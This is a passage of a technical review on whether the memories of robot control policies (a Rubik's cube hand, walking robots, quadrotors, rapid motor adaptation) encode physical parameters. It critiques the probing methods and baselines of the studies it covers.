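At the first step, the probe did little better than guessing, so the opening observation alone is not enough to predict the parameters. Its accuracy then rose quickly, to more than 80% for some parameters, as expected if the policy gathers information by handling the cube. The fingertip explanation remains possible, because the fingers may not be gripping the cube at the first step but usually are later.

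Accuracy for cube size was above 80% for both policies, while accuracy for cube mass was only 50–60%. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the memory stores information that matters for the task, because a larger cube makes rotating a face harder in a way that a heavier one doesn't. The block policy's memory contained more information about mass than the Rubik's cube policy's, which they attribute to the block policy tossing the block around, a motion that requires some care with force. These are plausible hypotheses, but Akkaya and colleagues didn't measure how much worse either policy would perform with a wrong estimate of mass. Mass may also simply be harder to infer from the positions of the fingertips and cube.

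Even the claim that the memory contains *some* information about mass is weakly supported. The probe predicted whether the block was heavier than 78 grams, in a range from 23 to 179. If the masses were uniformly distributed over that range, as the paper states, about 65% of the blocks were heavier than that, so a probe that always predicted "heavier" would exceed 60% accuracy.

A finer version of the probe divided cube size into eight equal bins, each a little over 2 millimetres wide, and gave a probability for each. With no information, the prediction has 3 bits of uncertainty. This uncertainty fell by about 0.9 bits in under five seconds and then levelled off near 2 bits, equivalent to four equally likely bins. Akkaya and colleagues conclude that the policy stores only as much information as it needs to act optimally.

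The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion. The probe was trained only on memory states from 4.8 seconds into a trial, so it would miss any further gain if the network represented size differently later. The noisy observations may also have contained no more information to extract. And the number measures the probe's confidence rather than how often it was right.

### Does wider randomization put more into the memory?

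If varied physics causes a policy to identify its environment, policies trained on wider ranges should carry more information about it. Akkaya and colleagues probed four block policies for cube size at 4.8 seconds. The table shows each policy's probe score and its average number of successes, out of a possible 50.

| Policy | ADR entropy | Training time | Successes in simulation | Successes on the physical hand | Probe accuracy |
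|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | −0.881 | 0.64 days | 21.0 | 1.4 | 68% |
| Medium | −0.135 | 4.37 days | 34.4 | 3.2 | 75% |
| Large | 0.126 | 13.76 days | 40.5 | 13.3 | 79% |
| XL | 0.305 | longer, with more computing power | 45.0 | 16.0 | 83% |

Accuracy rises with every step in ADR entropy. The standard errors are between 1.4 and 2.7 percentage points, so the difference between the first and last rows of the table is reliable, but neighbouring rows are hard to tell apart.

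Every other quantity in the table also rises from Small to Large. The three policies are snapshots of a single training run, so a policy with wider ranges has also trained for longer and is better at the task. Longer training could improve the memory by itself. A more skilful hand also keeps the block moving between its fingers, which produces more evidence about the block's size. The paper does not specify whether each policy was probed over the range it had reached in training. If it was, the probe had an easier task on the policies with wider ranges, because big blocks are easier to tell from small ones when the sizes differ more.

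Akkaya and colleagues had already trained a policy that could have separated these effects. It was trained with hand-chosen ranges for 13.78 days, using the same network and settings as Large. Its ADR entropy was at most −0.348, well below Large's, but it scored slightly higher in simulation, at 42.5. If its memory had contained much less information about cube size, the width of the ranges would have been the likely reason. They didn't include it in the probe comparison. They also didn't include a policy trained without randomization or an untrained network, so the table can't show how much information about cube size an LSTM would hold anyway.

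### Wiping the memory and changing the physics

Akkaya and colleagues also tested whether the policy's behaviour changed as if it were learning about its environment. They ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the Rubik's cube policy performed only flips, up to 50 per trial. A policy that identifies the physics during a trial should get faster as the trial goes on, and should slow down again if it loses that information or the information becomes wrong.

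The first flip was the slowest. Over the following flips, the average time fell by about 1.6 seconds and settled at about 4 seconds. The risk of failure also fell.

The average flip time can fall without any learning. If some environments cause both slow flips and early drops, perhaps because the cube is slippery, trials in them would count toward the average for the first flip but not for the fortieth. The policy would then seem to improve even if its behavior never changed. Akkaya and colleagues therefore averaged the times only over trials that reached all 50 flips, so every average covers the same environments. Part of the 1.6 seconds is still not due to learning, because each trial starts with the cube in a random position, whereas after a successful flip the hand already has a good hold on it.

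The more telling results came from interfering in the middle of a trial, after the 10th flip and again after the 30th.

Resetting the LSTM's state erases the policy's memory but leaves the hand, the cube and the physics unchanged. After a reset, the next flip took noticeably longer, and the times then came down again. The increase was smaller than the initial delay. The policy hardly ever dropped the cube, which Akkaya and colleagues attribute to the good hold it already had. The test shows that the policy was using something in its memory, but not that this was knowledge of the physics, because a reset also erases what the policy had gathered about the cube's current motion. The policy should regain that information within a few steps, so a slowdown lasting several flips would be better evidence for slowly gathered information.

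**Redrawing the physics.** In this test, the policy kept its memory while the simulator drew new values for all the randomized parameters. Flips slowed down and then recovered, as before, but the policy was more likely to fail than after a memory wipe. Akkaya and colleagues think it was still acting in a way that suited the old physics. If so, outdated information did more harm than no information, which would be strong evidence that the policy relies on what it has stored. But a sudden change in the cube's size or friction can loosen a grip whatever the memory contains. Akkaya and colleagues don't report a test that redrew the physics and wiped the memory at the same moment, which would have helped to separate the two causes.

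In the third test, Akkaya and colleagues disabled one randomly chosen joint of the hand partway through a trial. The risk of failure jumped and then gradually declined. In comparison trials where a joint was disabled from the start, the policy kept improving over all 50 flips but never did as well as with an intact hand.

The policy that lost a joint after ten flips never quite caught up with the one that had lacked it from the start. Akkaya and colleagues suggest either that its memory had "locked in" information about an intact hand and become harder to change, or that the other policy was ahead simply because it had at least ten more flips' experience with the broken joint.

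A third explanation is possible for the failure rates, which lack the protection that the averaged times have. When a joint is broken from the start, many of the trials with a broken vital joint end within the first ten flips, leaving the trials with less serious damage. When the joint breaks after the tenth flip, the trials with a broken vital joint are still included. The late-damaged group could therefore look worse even if both policies adapted equally well.

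The same tests with face rotations instead of flips gave comparable results. Together, the tests are good evidence that the policy adapts within a trial and that its memory is involved. They show less about what it remembers, because none of them changed the stored information about a single parameter and left the rest alone.

### The limits on the physical hand

Akkaya and colleagues ran these probes and perturbation tests only in simulation. The evidence from the real robot consists of success rates and some observations. In ten trials, the best policy completed a full, difficult scramble of the Rubik's cube (26 face rotations and 17 flips) 20% of the time and at least half of it 60% of the time. In a 2019 critique, the robotics researcher Irpan pointed out that these figures depended on a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angles of its faces. When the system had to read the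 angles from camera images, it got halfway in 20% of trials and never finished.

Irpan also stressed the importance of an accurate simulator. In one test with a simplified cube, better modelling of the hand's tendons and joints raised the average number of successes from 4.8 to 14.3. In his view, randomization can't replace better modelling when the simulator leaves out a force.

When Akkaya and colleagues reran the 2018 block policy on their updated equipment, its average fell from 18.8 successes to 4.0. They presume that changes to the hand and the simulation caused the drop. The result is another sign that a policy could adapt only to a limited extent by learning about its environment during a trial.

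They also noticed that the physical hand was more likely to drop the cube early in a trial, and again after it had been stuck on one face rotation for a while. They suggest that the memory did not yet contain information about the cube's properties in the first case and had lost it in the second. This fits the simulated results, but they didn't measure it.

### Robot hands in 2026

*Beyond Binary* (Pan, Coros and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest recent counterpart to the 2019 probe. The researchers trained a recurrent policy to balance a ball on a plate resting on a robot hand's fingertips. The policy received joint angles and readings from force-measuring touch sensors, but had no camera. A linear probe on the 256 numbers in its recurrent layer explained 76% of the variation in the ball's position along one axis and 62% along the other, but only 23% and 15% of the variation in its velocity.

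Pan and colleagues then ran the policy with balls of 50, 150 and 250 grams and reduced its memory states to two dimensions. As the trials went on, the states separated into clusters by mass, although the policy had received no supervision about mass. The result for the Rubik's cube was weaker. The difference may be due to the task or to the sensors, because a hand that senses force through a plate measures the weight on it fairly directly. The masses were also far apart, which may have helped. The clusters don't give an accuracy to compare with OpenAI's figures, and balls of different mass roll differently, so some of the separation may reflect the ball's position.

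Joint sensors alone can also provide information about an object's size and weight. In *Learning Robust Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation from Joint Sensors with Proprioceptive Transformer*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a tendon-driven hand that rotates a cube without cameras or touch sensors. In simulation, they compared the joint angles the controller commanded with those the joints reached. Without a cube, the two nearly matched. A larger cube stopped the fingers short of their commanded positions, and a heavier one pushed down the joints that supported it.

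Yao and colleagues' policy is a transformer that takes in the last ten readings, which cover half a second. It inferred the cube's position with an error of 13.7 millimetres, compared with 15.6 for an LSTM and 17.9 for a network that doesn't process the history as a sequence. This identification is explicit, because the network was trained to reproduce the cube's true position, supplied by the simulator, while it learned to imitate a teacher policy that knew that position. In-hand rotation by rapid motor adaptation also trains its estimate explicitly.

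When Yao and colleagues removed the extra training target from a version that used motor readings instead of joint sensors, the share of rotations the real hand completed without a drop fell from 98% to 35%. The hand then dropped the cube five times a minute on average. They ran only three one-minute trials per version, but the difference is large. In this system, learning to imitate good actions was apparently not enough to make the network extract the necessary information from the history.

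The sensor history can also contain information whether or not the policy stores it. In *Blind Dexterity*, Bhatt, Kaidanov and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to find and handle objects by feel. They also trained separate networks to estimate where the objects were, using the same tenth of a second of joint readings that the policy received. The estimates improved rapidly after contact. Because these networks received the sensor history and not the policy's internal state, their accuracy indicates what information was available to the policy, but not whether the policy stored it.

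Some of the most skilful robot hands now use very little history. In *No Eyes, No Problem*, Deshmukh, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained a four-fingered Shadow hand to circle two Baoding balls around each other in its palm, with ball mass and friction redrawn for each episode. In its best trial, the physical hand made 225 half-turns in a row without a camera. With touch sensors it averaged 34.75 full rotations before dropping a ball, while a policy with only joint sensing averaged 4.4. The policy is not recurrent and receives only the four most recent sets of readings, which cover less than a tenth of a second. It therefore has almost no way to estimate the balls' mass over several seconds, whereas OpenAI's policies appear to have estimated the size of a cube that way.

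## What do the memories of walking and flying policies contain?

A 2020 study of a walking robot compared the memories of policies trained with and without randomized physics, which OpenAI's hand studies had not done. Randomization gave no advantage for most parameters.

### A walking robot with and without randomization

*Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion* (Siekmann, Valluri et al., 2020) trained policies for Cassie, a two-legged robot. The simulator randomized 61 dynamics parameters in every episode. Joint damping varied by up to 50% in either direction and joint masses by up to 30%. The pelvis's centre of mass varied most, over a 31-centimetre range from front to back. Siekmann and colleagues chose this range because they suspected that the real robot's centre of mass was far from the simulated one.

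About 33 times a second, the policy received the desired speed, a clock signal for the stride, and estimates of the robot's orientation, joint positions and velocities. Training rewarded it for staying close to a reference walk. Neither the policy nor the critic received the dynamics parameters, so training relied more purely on reward than it did for the pushing arm of Peng and colleagues, whose critic received them.

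Siekmann and colleagues trained ten LSTMs and ten memoryless networks with randomization, and ten of each without it. They stopped every trial at 40 seconds.

| Policy | Randomized training | Average time walking in simulation | Average time walking on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | yes | 40.0 s | 40.0 s |
| Memoryless | yes | 22.1 s | not tested |
| LSTM | no | 23.5 s | 11.7 s |
| Memoryless | no | 14.8 s | 12.3 s |

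All ten LSTMs trained with randomization walked for the full 40 seconds on the real robot, as did two of the ten trained without it. Without randomization, the LSTMs earned much more reward in training than the memoryless networks, but they didn't walk for any longer on the robot. Siekmann and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the LSTMs had learned to exploit details of one particular simulation's physics.

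The memoryless networks trained with randomization shook so badly that testing them could have damaged the robot. This fits the earlier argument that a single fixed rule fails once the physics varies widely enough. The LSTMs may still have succeeded without estimating anything, because memory can also support a rule that tolerates many kinds of physics.

For each policy they examined, Siekmann and colleagues trained a decoder network to predict the true physics parameters from the policy's hidden states, using 40,000 pairs for training and 10,000 for testing. For most parameters, the decoder did no better on LSTMs trained with randomization than on those trained without, and both allowed a rough guess. The researchers think this is because any recurrent network compresses its recent past, which contains some information about the physics. Mikulik and colleagues ran into the same problem with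 untrained LSTMs in their bandit tasks. Being able to roughly decode joint damping from a walking policy's memory is therefore not evidence that the policy learned to identify it.

The exception was the front-to-back position of the pelvis's centre of mass, the parameter with the widest range. The decoder's average error was 30.8% for LSTMs trained with randomization and 62.4% for those trained without. Siekmann and colleagues suggest that the policies could tolerate the variation in damping and mass but not such large shifts in balance.

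The comparison is more trustworthy than the figures. The paper also gives the errors as 1.77 and 2.99 millimetres, which is 1% or less of the 31-centimetre range and hard to reconcile with such large percentages. It also reports no spread across training runs. Early falls may explain part of the difference. In simulation, the LSTMs trained without randomization fell within two seconds under four of the ten sets of physics. If the decoder's data included such falls, those networks had less time to gather information about the robot's balance.

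Physical constants are probably a small part of what a walking policy's memory holds. When Siekmann and colleagues projected an LSTM's hidden states onto two dimensions, the states formed a loop of 28 points, matching the clock cycle of the reference walk. Li and colleagues also found stable cycles in the hidden states of recurrent policies for mazes and video games. Position in the cycle dominates this kind of projection, and a shift caused by a heavier leg could easily go unnoticed, which is a good reason to train a decoder instead of relying on plots.

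### One small memory for a thousand quadrotors

The highest probe score for a physical constant comes from a flying policy. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) set out to train one policy that could fly almost any quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. They sampled 1,000 simulated quadrotors with different inertias and motor delays, masses from 20 grams to 5 kilograms, and thrust-to-weight ratios from 1.5 to 5. This ratio is the greatest lift the propellers can produce divided by the aircraft's weight, so a quadrotor with a ratio of 1 could barely hover.

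Eschmann and colleagues first tried to train a single recurrent policy by reinforcement learning and saw no signs of convergence. They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate memoryless teacher for each of the 1,000 quadrotors, and trained one recurrent student to imitate them all. The student is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. Its memory holds 16 numbers, and it has 2,084 trainable parameters in total. It receives the aircraft's position, orientation and velocities, and its own last motor commands, but not the physical parameters, the motor speeds or the wind force.

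The student's training target was the teacher's motor commands. If $\pi^*_\mu(s_t)$ is the command that the teacher for physics $\mu$ would give in state $s_t$, training minimizes the average of

$$\lVert \pi(h_t)-\pi^*_\mu(s_t)\rVert^2,$$

and the best possible student is

$$\pi(h_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[\pi^*_\mu(s_t)\mid h_t\big].$$

The student learns to output the average of the teachers' commands, weighted by how probable each aircraft is given the history. A quadrotor with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 2 needs half its full thrust to hover, while one with a ratio of 4 needs a quarter. A student that couldn't tell them apart would choose a thrust in between, so the first would sink and the second would climb. The identification is still implicit, because nobody trained the student to output $\mu$. But imitation is a much more direct signal than reward, because at every step the student receives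 the correct command for the aircraft it is flying. RAPTOR therefore can't show that reward alone would have produced the same memory.

To see what the student had stored, Eschmann and colleagues flew 100 new simulated episodes with each of the 1,000 training quadrotors and fitted a linear probe to the hidden state. The probe predicted the thrust-to-weight ratio with a mean squared error of 0.047, or a typical error of about 0.2, and explained 94.9% of the variation in the ratio ($R^2 = 0.949$). In a plotted recovery from a steep tilt, the estimate quickly came close to the true value and then kept improving.

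A score that high is impressive for 16 numbers, but it needs a baseline that Eschmann and colleagues don't report, a probe on the student's current inputs. For this policy the omission is serious. All the simulated quadrotors share one curve relating motor command $c$, between 0 and 1, to the fraction of full thrust:

$$0.032+0.131\,c+0.837\,c^2 .$$

For a quadrotor with ratio $r$ to hover, this fraction must equal $1/r$, so the command is about 0.67 for a ratio of 2 and 0.44 for a ratio of 4. The student's inputs include the previous command, so once the aircraft hovers steadily, a single observation is almost enough to determine the ratio.

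The hidden state also has to contain whatever the output layer needs to produce the next command, and a linear probe can read that too. An integral controller, which keeps adjusting its command until the height error is gone, would reach the same hover command without estimating any parameter. An accurate reading early in a recovery, before the aircraft has settled, would be better evidence of identification. The plotted flight suggests that this happens, but it is only one flight.

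Probing a student trained without variety would also have been useful for comparison. Eschmann and colleagues trained students on smaller numbers of teachers to see how performance depended on that number, but they report the probe only for the final policy, not for those students or an untrained network.

They used 80% of the data to fit the probe and 20% to test it, but didn't say whether they split the data by aircraft or by episode. If they split it by episode, the same quadrotors appeared in both parts. A linear probe on 16 numbers is too simple to memorize 1,000 aircraft, so the overlap probably didn't inflate the score much. But the student had trained on all 1,000, so with either split, the score doesn't show how accurately its memory reflects the ratio of a quadrotor that is new to it.

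### Real aircraft, added weight and a ratio of 12

In the flight tests, the student flew ten new, real quadrotors without retraining. They weighed between 32 grams and 2.4 kilograms and had various motors, propellers and control software. They followed a 5.5-second figure-eight with an average error of 20 centimetres. On the Crazyflie, a small research drone, the error was 19 centimetres, compared with 17 for a policy trained specifically for that drone. Eschmann and colleagues list a thrust-to-weight ratio for only four of the ten aircraft, and all four lie between 1.75 and 3.9, well within the training range. One aircraft had a flexible frame, which the training simulator didn't model.

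In outdoor tests, one quadrotor carried water bottles weighing up to 1.2 kilograms, which doubled its take-off weight. It could still hover with the full load, and it could follow trajectories with half that load. If the listed thrust-to-weight ratio of 3.2 is for the unloaded aircraft, the full load reduced the ratio to about 1.6, close to the lowest value in training.

In another test, they rested a tool on top of a quadrotor in flight. The policy adjusted quickly and did not settle at a lower height. A controller that reacted only to the current height and speed would normally hover a little too low under the extra weight, so the policy must have carried over information from earlier steps. As with the probe, that information could be an estimate of the new ratio or a running correction.

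The policy's sensitivity to delays is a clue to where it gets its information. On several of the drones, the velocity readings arrived late and the aircraft bobbed up and down. Eschmann and colleagues reproduced the bobbing in simulation by delaying velocity by 10 to 30 milliseconds. They infer that the policy uses changes in velocity to work out how much acceleration its recent commands caused. This would explain why late readings do so much harm. The same method gave the ratio of motor strength to mass in the first section's block example.

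Eschmann and colleagues also tried a simulated racing quadrotor with a ratio of about 12, although training had only covered ratios up to 5. It remained stable and followed fast trajectories, but with a substantial height error. Limiting its ratio to 5 restored excellent tracking. A likely reason for the error is that the memory can't represent such a powerful aircraft. Each number in a GRU's memory stays between −1 and 1, so the student's way of encoding ratios up to 5 may have left little room for higher ones. They didn't probe the memory during these flights, so the fault could also lie in how the policy converts its memory into commands.

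### Information that the training target asks for

Some policies store physical information because their designers trained them to. In *SleepWalking*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied legged robots that climb stairs without cameras or any other way to sense the terrain ahead. The policy is an LSTM trained mainly on reward. During training, a second network also had to reconstruct the body's velocity, a noise-free version of the policy's next observation, and a grid of terrain heights around the robot from the policy's internal state. This second network is meant to make the policy retain that information, and it is not used when the robot runs.

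The signal passes from the memory to the motor commands through a shared layer and then two more layers that only the reward trains directly. Pan, Wang and colleagues froze the policy and fitted linear probes at each of these layers to predict either the true value of a quantity or the second network's reconstruction of it, which may be wrong. They used separate simulated environments for fitting and testing. The table gives the $R^2$ for a humanoid robot at the last layer before the commands.

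| Quantity | True value | Reconstruction | Role in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous action | 0.97 | 1.00 | input and target |
| Body's linear velocity | 0.76 | 0.88 | target only |
| Forward slope of the terrain | 0.66 | 0.93 | derived from a target |
| Terrain heights | 0.54 | 0.92 | target only |
| Joint velocities | 0.50 | 0.68 | input and target |
| Body's angular velocity | 0.46 | 0.59 | input and target |

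The terrain scores are the most informative because the policy can't sense the ground ahead. An $R^2$ of 0.54 for the true heights therefore means that its internal state contains information from earlier contact. Pan, Wang and colleagues tracked the reconstructed slope during one simulated climb. When a foot first hit a stair, it was 0.175 radians, while the true slope was about 0.3. Less than half a second later, it had overshot to more than 0.5, and it approached the true value only after the robot had a foot on the first step.

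They emphasize that the information is still linearly readable at the last layer, although the reconstruction target doesn't train the last two layers directly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because layers with random weights would also let much of their input through. They don't report probing such layers. Linear readability also doesn't measure which information the policy has access to. The policy receives the joint velocities directly at every step, yet only half of their variation is linearly readable just before the motor commands.

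Every quantity in the table was a training target or derived from one, so the scores show that this kind of training works, but they don't show that a policy would store the same information without being trained to. The simulator also randomized friction, link masses and motor stiffness, but Pan, Wang and colleagues didn't probe for any of them. They also trained a version on reward alone, which climbed less difficult terrain. Probing that version for terrain height would have shown how much of the information arises without the extra target.

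When they repeated the probes on a four-legged robot, the Go1, they found broadly the same pattern. Reconstructed terrain heights were less readable on the Go1 (0.72) than on the humanoid, while the direction of gravity relative to the body was more readable (0.85, compared with 0.69 on the humanoid). They suggest that the four-legged robot represents slopes more through the tilt of its body.

An even more direct way to get physical information into a memory is to supply it as an input. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) examines a recurrent network that predicts how various four-legged robots will move. The network receives a description of the robot's body at every step. Its recurrent states form separate clusters for different robots, but because of that input, the clusters don't show that the network inferred anything about the body.

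### Recent policies trained on reward alone

Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) provide a better example of body information that a policy wasn't given in *LocoFormer*. They trained a transformer by reinforcement learning on randomly generated two- and four-legged robots, some with wheels, and also randomized masses and other dynamics parameters. The policy receives no description of its body, but it can use up to about 18 seconds of its own past.

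After training, Liu and colleagues ran the policy on four humanoid variants in 4,096 simulated trials and tracked the average output of its second layer. The outputs for the four bodies were similar during the first second but had formed separate clusters by five seconds. This suggests that the policy gathers information about the body by moving, since a difference visible in the first observation would have separated the clusters at once.

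Liu and colleagues describe the clusters as "stable, embodiment-specific internal models", which goes beyond the evidence. Robots with different bodies also walk differently, so a layer that only reflected the current gait would produce similar clusters once each robot was walking steadily. Liu and colleagues report no probe for any particular parameter, such as leg length or mass, so it is unclear what distinguishes the clusters.

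A GRU, an ordinary recurrent network, trained in the same way averaged 0.37 on ten unfamiliar robots, compared with 0.96 for the transformer. The score measures how far the robot moved towards a goal, with 1 as the maximum. Together with Eschmann and colleagues' failed first attempt, this suggests that reward alone can be too weak a training signal for a recurrent network when the robots' bodies vary greatly. Neither group set out to test that, and better tuning might have helped.

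A reward-trained memory can also hold readable information about things other than physical constants. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent policy to steer a simulated drone through traffic. Readings about other aircraft sometimes drop out, so remembering earlier readings can help the policy. They report that variables describing the task were readable from the policy's hidden state, but less so after another controller had temporarily taken over.

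The scores in these studies are on different scales, so a larger number doesn't mean that a memory contains more. The last column of the table lists what each result can be compared with. Only the comparison for Cassie removes randomization and keeps the rest of the training the same.

| Robot and study | Training method | Quantity read | Score | Comparison used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassie, Siekmann and colleagues | reward, 61 randomized parameters | front-to-back centre of mass of the pelvis | 30.8% error | 62.4% error without randomization |
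| Cassie, same study | same | most other parameters | rough guesses | no worse without randomization |
| Quadrotors, Eschmann and colleagues | imitation of 1,000 teachers | thrust-to-weight ratio | $R^2$ 0.949 | none |
| Humanoid, Pan, Wang and colleagues | reward plus reconstruction | true terrain heights | $R^2$ 0.54 | 0.92 for the network's own reconstruction |
| Four humanoids, Liu and colleagues | reward, randomly generated bodies | which body | clusters by 5 s, no score | same layer in the first second |

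## How does rapid motor adaptation estimate the environment, and what does its latent vector hold?

If reward alone is too weak a signal to train a policy's memory, researchers can use teacher–student learning, in which only the teacher has privileged information. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) did this for the four-legged robot ANYmal in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, because direct reinforcement learning had not produced a rough-terrain policy within a reasonable time. Their teacher received the exact shape of the ground and its contact with the feet, and it guided a student that learned to walk using only a history of readings from the robot's joint and motion sensors.

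*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) introduced rapid motor adaptation (RMA), which keeps the teacher's policy unchanged and trains a second network to supply the privileged input that the real robot lacks. Yu and colleagues had done something similar with a list of physical parameters. RMA replaces the list with a short learned code, the extrinsics vector.

### Phase 1: reward shapes the code

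The robot was the A1, a 12-kilogram quadruped with twelve motors. In simulation, 17 numbers $e_t$ described its environment: three for the payload's mass and position on the body, twelve for the strengths of the motors, one for friction and one for the height of the terrain under the feet. An encoder $\mu$ compressed them into the eight numbers of the extrinsics vector $z_t$, which the base policy $\pi$ received as an extra input:

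$$z_t=\mu(e_t),\qquad a_t=\pi(x_t,a_{t-1},z_t).$$

Here $x_t$ contains the robot's 30 sensor readings, including its joint angles and which feet touch the ground. The action $a_t$ is a target angle for each of the twelve joints.

Reinforcement learning trained the two networks together. The reward increased with forward speed up to 0.35 metres per second and decreased with wasted effort, hard footfalls and jerky motion. The eight numbers had no preset meanings, and training adjusted the encoder that produces them only to increase the reward. If two combinations of payload and motor strength require the same correction, the encoder can give both the same vector. This phase took about a day on one desktop computer and covered 1.2 billion simulated steps, with the physics changing every 2.5 seconds on average.

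### Phase 2: estimating the code from half a second of motion

The real robot has no access to $e_t$, so Kumar and colleagues trained an *adaptation module* $\phi$ to predict the vector from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second:

$$\hat z_t=\phi(x_{t-50:t-1},\,a_{t-50:t-1}),\qquad \text{minimizing } \lVert \hat z_t-z_t\rVert^2 .$$

Rapid motor adaptation can estimate the environment because the gap between commanded and actual joint angles depends on it, as Yao and colleagues found for a hand holding a cube. During training, the output of the phase 1 encoder is the target for this estimate.

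The module also had to train on its own mistakes. If it had trained only on smooth walks produced with the true vector, it would have failed once a wrong estimate made the robot stumble, as the first version of Yu and colleagues' system did. Kumar and colleagues had the module supply the base policy's vectors from the start, before it had any training. Its vectors were meaningless and the robot moved badly, but the simulator recorded the motion together with the true vector. They used these recordings to update the module and repeated the procedure 1,000 times. The robot moved better as the estimates improved, but each new set of recordings still included the module's current mistakes.

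On the robot, the base policy ran 100 times a second and the adaptation module 10 times a second, because the A1's computer was too slow to process the 50-step history at the full rate. The policy used the latest vector available. Kumar and colleagues found that the slower updates did no harm, since the vector changes slowly compared with the position of a leg.

### What the estimate added

The simulation tests used parameter ranges slightly wider than those in training, and the physics changed about once a second. The results average three training runs with 1,000 episodes each.

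| Policy | What it receives about the environment | Success | Distance walked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy with the true vector | exact vector from the simulator | 76.2% | 1.35 m |
| RMA | vector estimated from history | 73.5% | 1.34 m |
| Cautious policy trained by domain randomization | nothing | 62.4% | 1.13 m |
| Explicit estimation | the parameters, estimated from history | 56.5% | 1.17 m |
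| Base policy without the adaptation module | no estimate | 52.1% | 1.15 m |

Estimating the vector instead of receiving its true value lowered performance by less than three percentage points. Without the module, the base policy did worse than the cautious policy, which had never relied on such information. On the physical robot, the base policy alone rarely fell under heavy payloads, but it also did not move forward. *DMAP* (2022) found a similarly small loss from estimation in simulated walkers with altered bodies, where RMA earned about as much reward as a policy that received the true body parameters.

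Kumar and colleagues also considered a single network that goes directly from the history to the action. They report that it walked unnaturally and performed poorly in simulation, but give no figures. Missing information can't explain the failure, because the adaptation module and base policy together are also a function from recent history to action. The difference must be in how easily training finds that function. The result doesn't apply to every robot, since Siekmann and colleagues' recurrent policies for Cassie learned from reward alone and walked on the real robot, although they had a reference walk to follow.

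RMA's two-phase design limits what it can show about emergent encoding, because the designers chose the 17 parameters, gave them to the encoder and trained the adaptation module to reproduce the encoder's output. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* calls estimating such latent codes "implicit" because it doesn't recover the physical parameters. But the encoder receives the payload as an input, so finding payload information in the latent vector is unsurprising, unlike finding cube size in the memory of OpenAI's hand policy.

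In RMA, training determines which combinations of parameters the latent vector keeps. But reward only encourages the encoder to include useful information, not to remove the rest, so only the limit of eight numbers forces it to lose anything. That limit doesn't measure how many combinations matter. *A Learning-based Quadcopter Controller with Extreme Adaptation* (2024), which applies the method to drones, also uses eight numbers, and it chose that size by searching for the one that trained best.

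### The oil patch and the sandbag

Kumar and colleagues examined the estimated vector on the physical robot in two trials. In one, the robot had to cross an oiled plastic sheet with its feet covered in plastic, and it succeeded in 90% of attempts. In the crossing they plotted, the robot began to slip after about two seconds, and the first and fifth numbers of the vector changed. The robot then roughly regained its normal stepping rhythm, with slightly more torque at the knee, while the two numbers stayed at their new values.

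The supplement to *RMA* describes the other trial, in which the researchers threw a 5-kilogram bag onto the robot's back mid-run. The body dipped and then recovered. The second and seventh numbers in the latent vector jumped and stayed shifted, and the knee torque stayed higher than before.

The adaptation module has no memory beyond half a second, so it must have kept the vector shifted by repeatedly recomputing it from motion that still showed the slippery floor or the extra weight. If the robot stood still on oil, the module would have no slipping to detect. A recurrent policy, by contrast, can retain what it has learned about friction after the evidence stops.

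The trials show that the vector responds to friction and load, but not how accurately it represents either. Kumar and colleagues plotted two numbers out of eight, a different pair each time, and didn't report a probe for friction or payload. The individual numbers have no natural meaning in any case. Let $W$ be the weights through which the policy reads the vector, and let $A$ be any invertible matrix. Then

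$$(WA^{-1})(Az)=Wz,$$

so an encoder that outputs $Az$ can produce exactly the same actions as one that outputs $z$. Reward therefore doesn't favour an encoder with one number for friction over an encoder that spreads friction across all eight.

*Learning a Single Near-hover Position Controller for Vastly Different Quadcopters* (2022) plots every component of the latent vector as increasing weight is added to a hovering drone. The drone took about two seconds to detect each disturbance, update the vector and settle at its target position.

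### Hands, two-legged robots and arms

An experiment with a robot hand showed more clearly what the vector contains. In *In-Hand Object Rotation via Rapid Motor Adaptation*, Qi, Kumar and colleagues (2022) trained a four-fingered hand to turn objects on its fingertips without a camera or touch sensors. The encoder took in nine values (the object's position, size, mass, centre of mass and friction) and produced eight, so it compressed them very little.

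In one continuous run on the real hand, Qi and colleagues changed the object every 30 seconds. One number in the vector was higher for wider objects, and another was lower for heavier ones. These appear to be two separate signals, because size and mass weren't closely linked among the six objects. The second-heaviest, for example, was also the second-smallest. With an irregular object, the size signal varied as the object turned, which Qi and colleagues attribute to the changing width between the fingertips. If they are right, the number tracks the width the fingers are currently holding, even though training used only plain cylinders.

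They also reduced the whole vector to a two-dimensional map, on which objects of different sizes and weights tended to occupy separate regions. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) got a less orderly result in *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told*, where they object that such codes are tied to parameters chosen in advance. When they varied the mass of one simulated walker and the joint damping of another, the maps of RMA's vectors were scattered, with no clear order. They were testing RMA as a rival to their own method, and maps of this kind distort distances, so neither result can substitute for a probe whose error is measured.

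A vector can also contain information that the robot has no means of recovering. Kumar, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots*, applied the method to Cassie, the two-legged robot that Siekmann and colleagues had used. The encoder compressed 147 privileged values into eight, and the adaptation module used a history of about two seconds. Its error stayed too high however long they trained it. The lowest possible error for any module is

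$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_t-\mathbb{E}[z_t\mid h_t]\rVert^2 ,$$

where $h_t$ is the history available to the module. This is zero only if the history fully determines the vector. Phase 1 does nothing to ensure that, because the simulator provides every value for free and reward favours any that help, whether or not the robot could infer them from its own motion.

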